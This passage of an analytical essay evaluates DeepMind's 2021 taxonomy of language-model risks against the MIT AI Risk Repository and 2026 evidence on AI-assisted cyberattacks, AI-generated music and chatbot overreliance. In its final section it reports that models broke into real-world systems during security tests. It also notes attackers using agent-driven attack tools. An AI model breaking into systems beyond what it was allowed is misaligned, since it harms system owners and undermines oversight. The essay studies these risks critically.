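| Risk area in 2021 | Domain in the repository | Subdomains with no risk from the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity | None |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems |
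| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | None |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Competition between developers; governance failure |
| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from many AI systems interacting |

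The 2021 paper covers 13 of the 24 subdomains. The typical document covers eight and the broadest covers 20, so this is good coverage for a paper limited to language models. But the repository's scheme grew out of the paper's successor, so some overlap is to be expected. The sorting also relied on judgement, because a single reviewer assigned each risk to the one most relevant subdomain, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. This may be why the 2021 paper is not counted as covering the pollution of the information ecosystem, although its abstract mentions the erosion of trust in shared information.

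The 2021 paper is the most cited of the 74 documents, with 1,106 citations on Google Scholar in November 2025. Researchers also cite papers to disagree with them, so the repository itself is better evidence of use. Its risk categories derive from DeepMind's list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also uses these categories to sort AI laws, standards, policies and reports of real incidents. According to the initiative, other organisations have built risk controls and governance tools on them.

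### Reported incidents

One document in version 4, by Li and colleagues (2025), allows a rough check of the whole 2021 list. It classifies failures in generative AI, based on 499 publicly reported incidents. Slattery and colleagues coded it as covering 12 of the 13 subdomains in which the 2021 paper has a risk. The exception is the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, which happens slowly across society and would rarely appear as an incident.

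This suggests that the 2021 authors mostly worried about the right things. It does not show how often each harm occurs, since a subdomain can count as covered with very few incidents, and journalists report a chatbot's insult more readily than a rejected job application. It also does not show that the paper was far-sighted about all 12, because its authors had already labelled about half of their risks as observed, and the anticipated risks are a harder test of foresight.

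### Help with cyberattacks

The 2021 paper labelled the use of language models to write code for cyberattacks as an anticipated risk. Its authors kept that label in 2022.

In September 2026 the evidence was still mixed. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

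Two months later, in November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using security-testing tools in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

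The 2021 paper's label for this risk, "anticipated", was out of date by autumn 2026 at the latest. The paper was right about the danger but described a narrower version of it, in which a person asks a model for harmful code. The attackers of 2026 gave much of the work to agents.

The NCSC said that the attackers' tools gave them speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no capability that a typical attacker would have lacked. It also said that they were exploiting no new weaknesses. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

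In December, however, the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two publications can both be right, because the November report was about the tools attackers already had and the December post is about the progress of the most advanced models. That progress does mean the reassuring part of the November report may not stay true for long.

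The phrase "a marked rise" also gives no count. Investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, and some attackers would have chosen the same targets without it. The report is good evidence that the predicted misuse is happening, but it doesn't reliably show how much damage AI has added.

### Harm to creative work

The 2021 authors thought that automation based on language models might undermine parts of the creative economy. They labelled this risk "anticipated" too, and kept the label in 2022.

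Some of the best figures come from music, because the French streaming service Deezer has detected and tagged fully AI-generated tracks since 2025. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer*, an article for the technology site Clubic, that these tracks exceeded half of the service's daily uploads for the first time in July 2026. By October, nearly 90,000 were arriving every day. They accounted for only 1 to 3% of listening, according to Song's (2026) report for the Korean news site Wikitree.

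Hardly anyone hears the large volume of AI music on Deezer, partly because the company leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. It has excluded more than 42 million so far, according to a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The share could be much higher on a service that recommended AI tracks like any other music, so the small audience on Deezer doesn't show that human musicians have little to fear.

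Listeners may not notice the difference. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 74% of those who used streaming services did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. According to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people had some. The two figures may not describe the same group, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people listen to AI music without knowing it. In the same survey, 69% thought that it threatened artists' livelihoods.

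That last figure measures worry, not lost income. Upload and stream counts don't measure what musicians earn, and Deezer's data will not include a composer who loses an advertising commission to a music generator. These numbers show that competing work has arrived in enormous quantities, but they don't prove the economic harm described in the 2021 paper.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the paper, because it covered only language models. A songwriter might lose work to a language model that writes lyrics, but the tracks on Deezer also need a system that generates sound. The prediction has held up better outside language models than its authors had reason to claim.

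### Overreliance on chatbots

Weidinger and colleagues expected that people who talk with a humanlike system would overestimate its abilities and use it unsafely. They also expected these conversations to create new ways to manipulate people or get private information out of them. In 2021 and 2022, they labeled both risks "anticipated".

Slattery and colleagues classified two collections of real incidents as including overreliance or unsafe use. One is the set of 499 incidents that Li and colleagues analysed, and the other is a 2024 report by Stanley and Lettie for MITRE, an American research organisation, which drew on 135 chatbot incidents. This is probably enough to change the label for overreliance to "observed".

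Incident reports cannot establish how much harm humanlike chatbots cause, because they have no comparison group. If someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, the report cannot show whether that person would have found equally bad advice through a search engine. The benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined would not measure this harm either, because they score a model's text and not whether people rely on it too much. A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that differ only in how human they seem, and compare how often people in each group accept wrong answers.

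Later writers also disagree about the cause. They attribute 45% of the overreliance risks in the repository mainly to human decisions, 23% to the AI system, and 32% to an interaction between the two or to no clearly specified cause. The "human" category combines users who trust too easily with companies that make their products seem human to win that trust. The 2021 paper was more specific, tracing such harms partly to product design decisions.

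### What the list left out

The 2021 paper's largest gap is the repository's seventh domain, the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. The paper lists no risks in this domain, which appears in 78% of the repository's documents and contains 26% of its risks, more than any other domain.

Part of this gap was deliberate, since the 2021 paper set aside risks that were several years off. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) broke into real-world systems during security tests. Martin reported in September that most of these break-ins were simple and that some relied on login details left exposed.

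The nearest entry in the 2021 list is help with cyberattacks, but the list places it under malicious uses, in which a person intends harm. A security evaluation tests what a model can do and need not involve a malicious user. Nearly all the 2021 risks come from what a model writes or who benefits from it, and the list has no heading for harmful actions a system takes on its own. Such actions do not prove that a model's goals conflicted with its makers', since a capable model in a badly isolated test might reach an outside system simply by pursuing its assigned task. Either way, a developer who used the 2021 list as a checklist would have found no item that prompted a check for such actions.

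The authors already answer this criticism in the paper by describing the list as a starting point for others to update. They can also fairly say that five years is "several years", that they had little evidence about such systems in 2021, and that they told readers what they were leaving out. But they presented the list as an exercise in foresight, and leaving out risks from distant capabilities works only if they can judge how distant those capabilities are. They treated cyberattacks as a near-term risk and harmful action by AI systems as a distant one, but both had happened by 2026.

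Some of the same researchers later updated their work. The June 2022 version still had the gap, but in 2023 Weidinger and several of her co-authors published a paper on evaluating generative AI, and the repository lists AI pursuing its own goals among the risks that paper covers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), with Iason Gabriel as first author, also covers dangerous capabilities. The exclusion was reasonable for a paper about the language models of 2021, and became a serious fault only where people kept using the old list as if it were complete.

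That defence does not extend to omitting competition between developers or failures of governance. Neither risk depended on future capabilities, and the 2021 paper noted that several laboratories were pursuing language models. It discussed what organisations owe the public, but its 21 risks do not include a company releasing an unsafe model to keep up with a rival, or regulators falling behind. All 23 authors had a DeepMind affiliation, which may have made these risks harder to see or to write down, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because most other lists omit them too. Only 21% of the documents in the repository include competition between developers, and 27% include governance failure.

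Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, made a different criticism in an undated reading note on the paper. He found its discussion of misuse and economic upheaval "fairly light", though it introduced him to harms he had not considered, such as the exploitation of users' trust. Misuse accounts for four of the paper's 21 risks, or 19%, compared with 16% of the risks in the repository. The criticism is stronger if it concerns the depth of the discussion, because the paper left the likelihood of all four misuse risks to later research.
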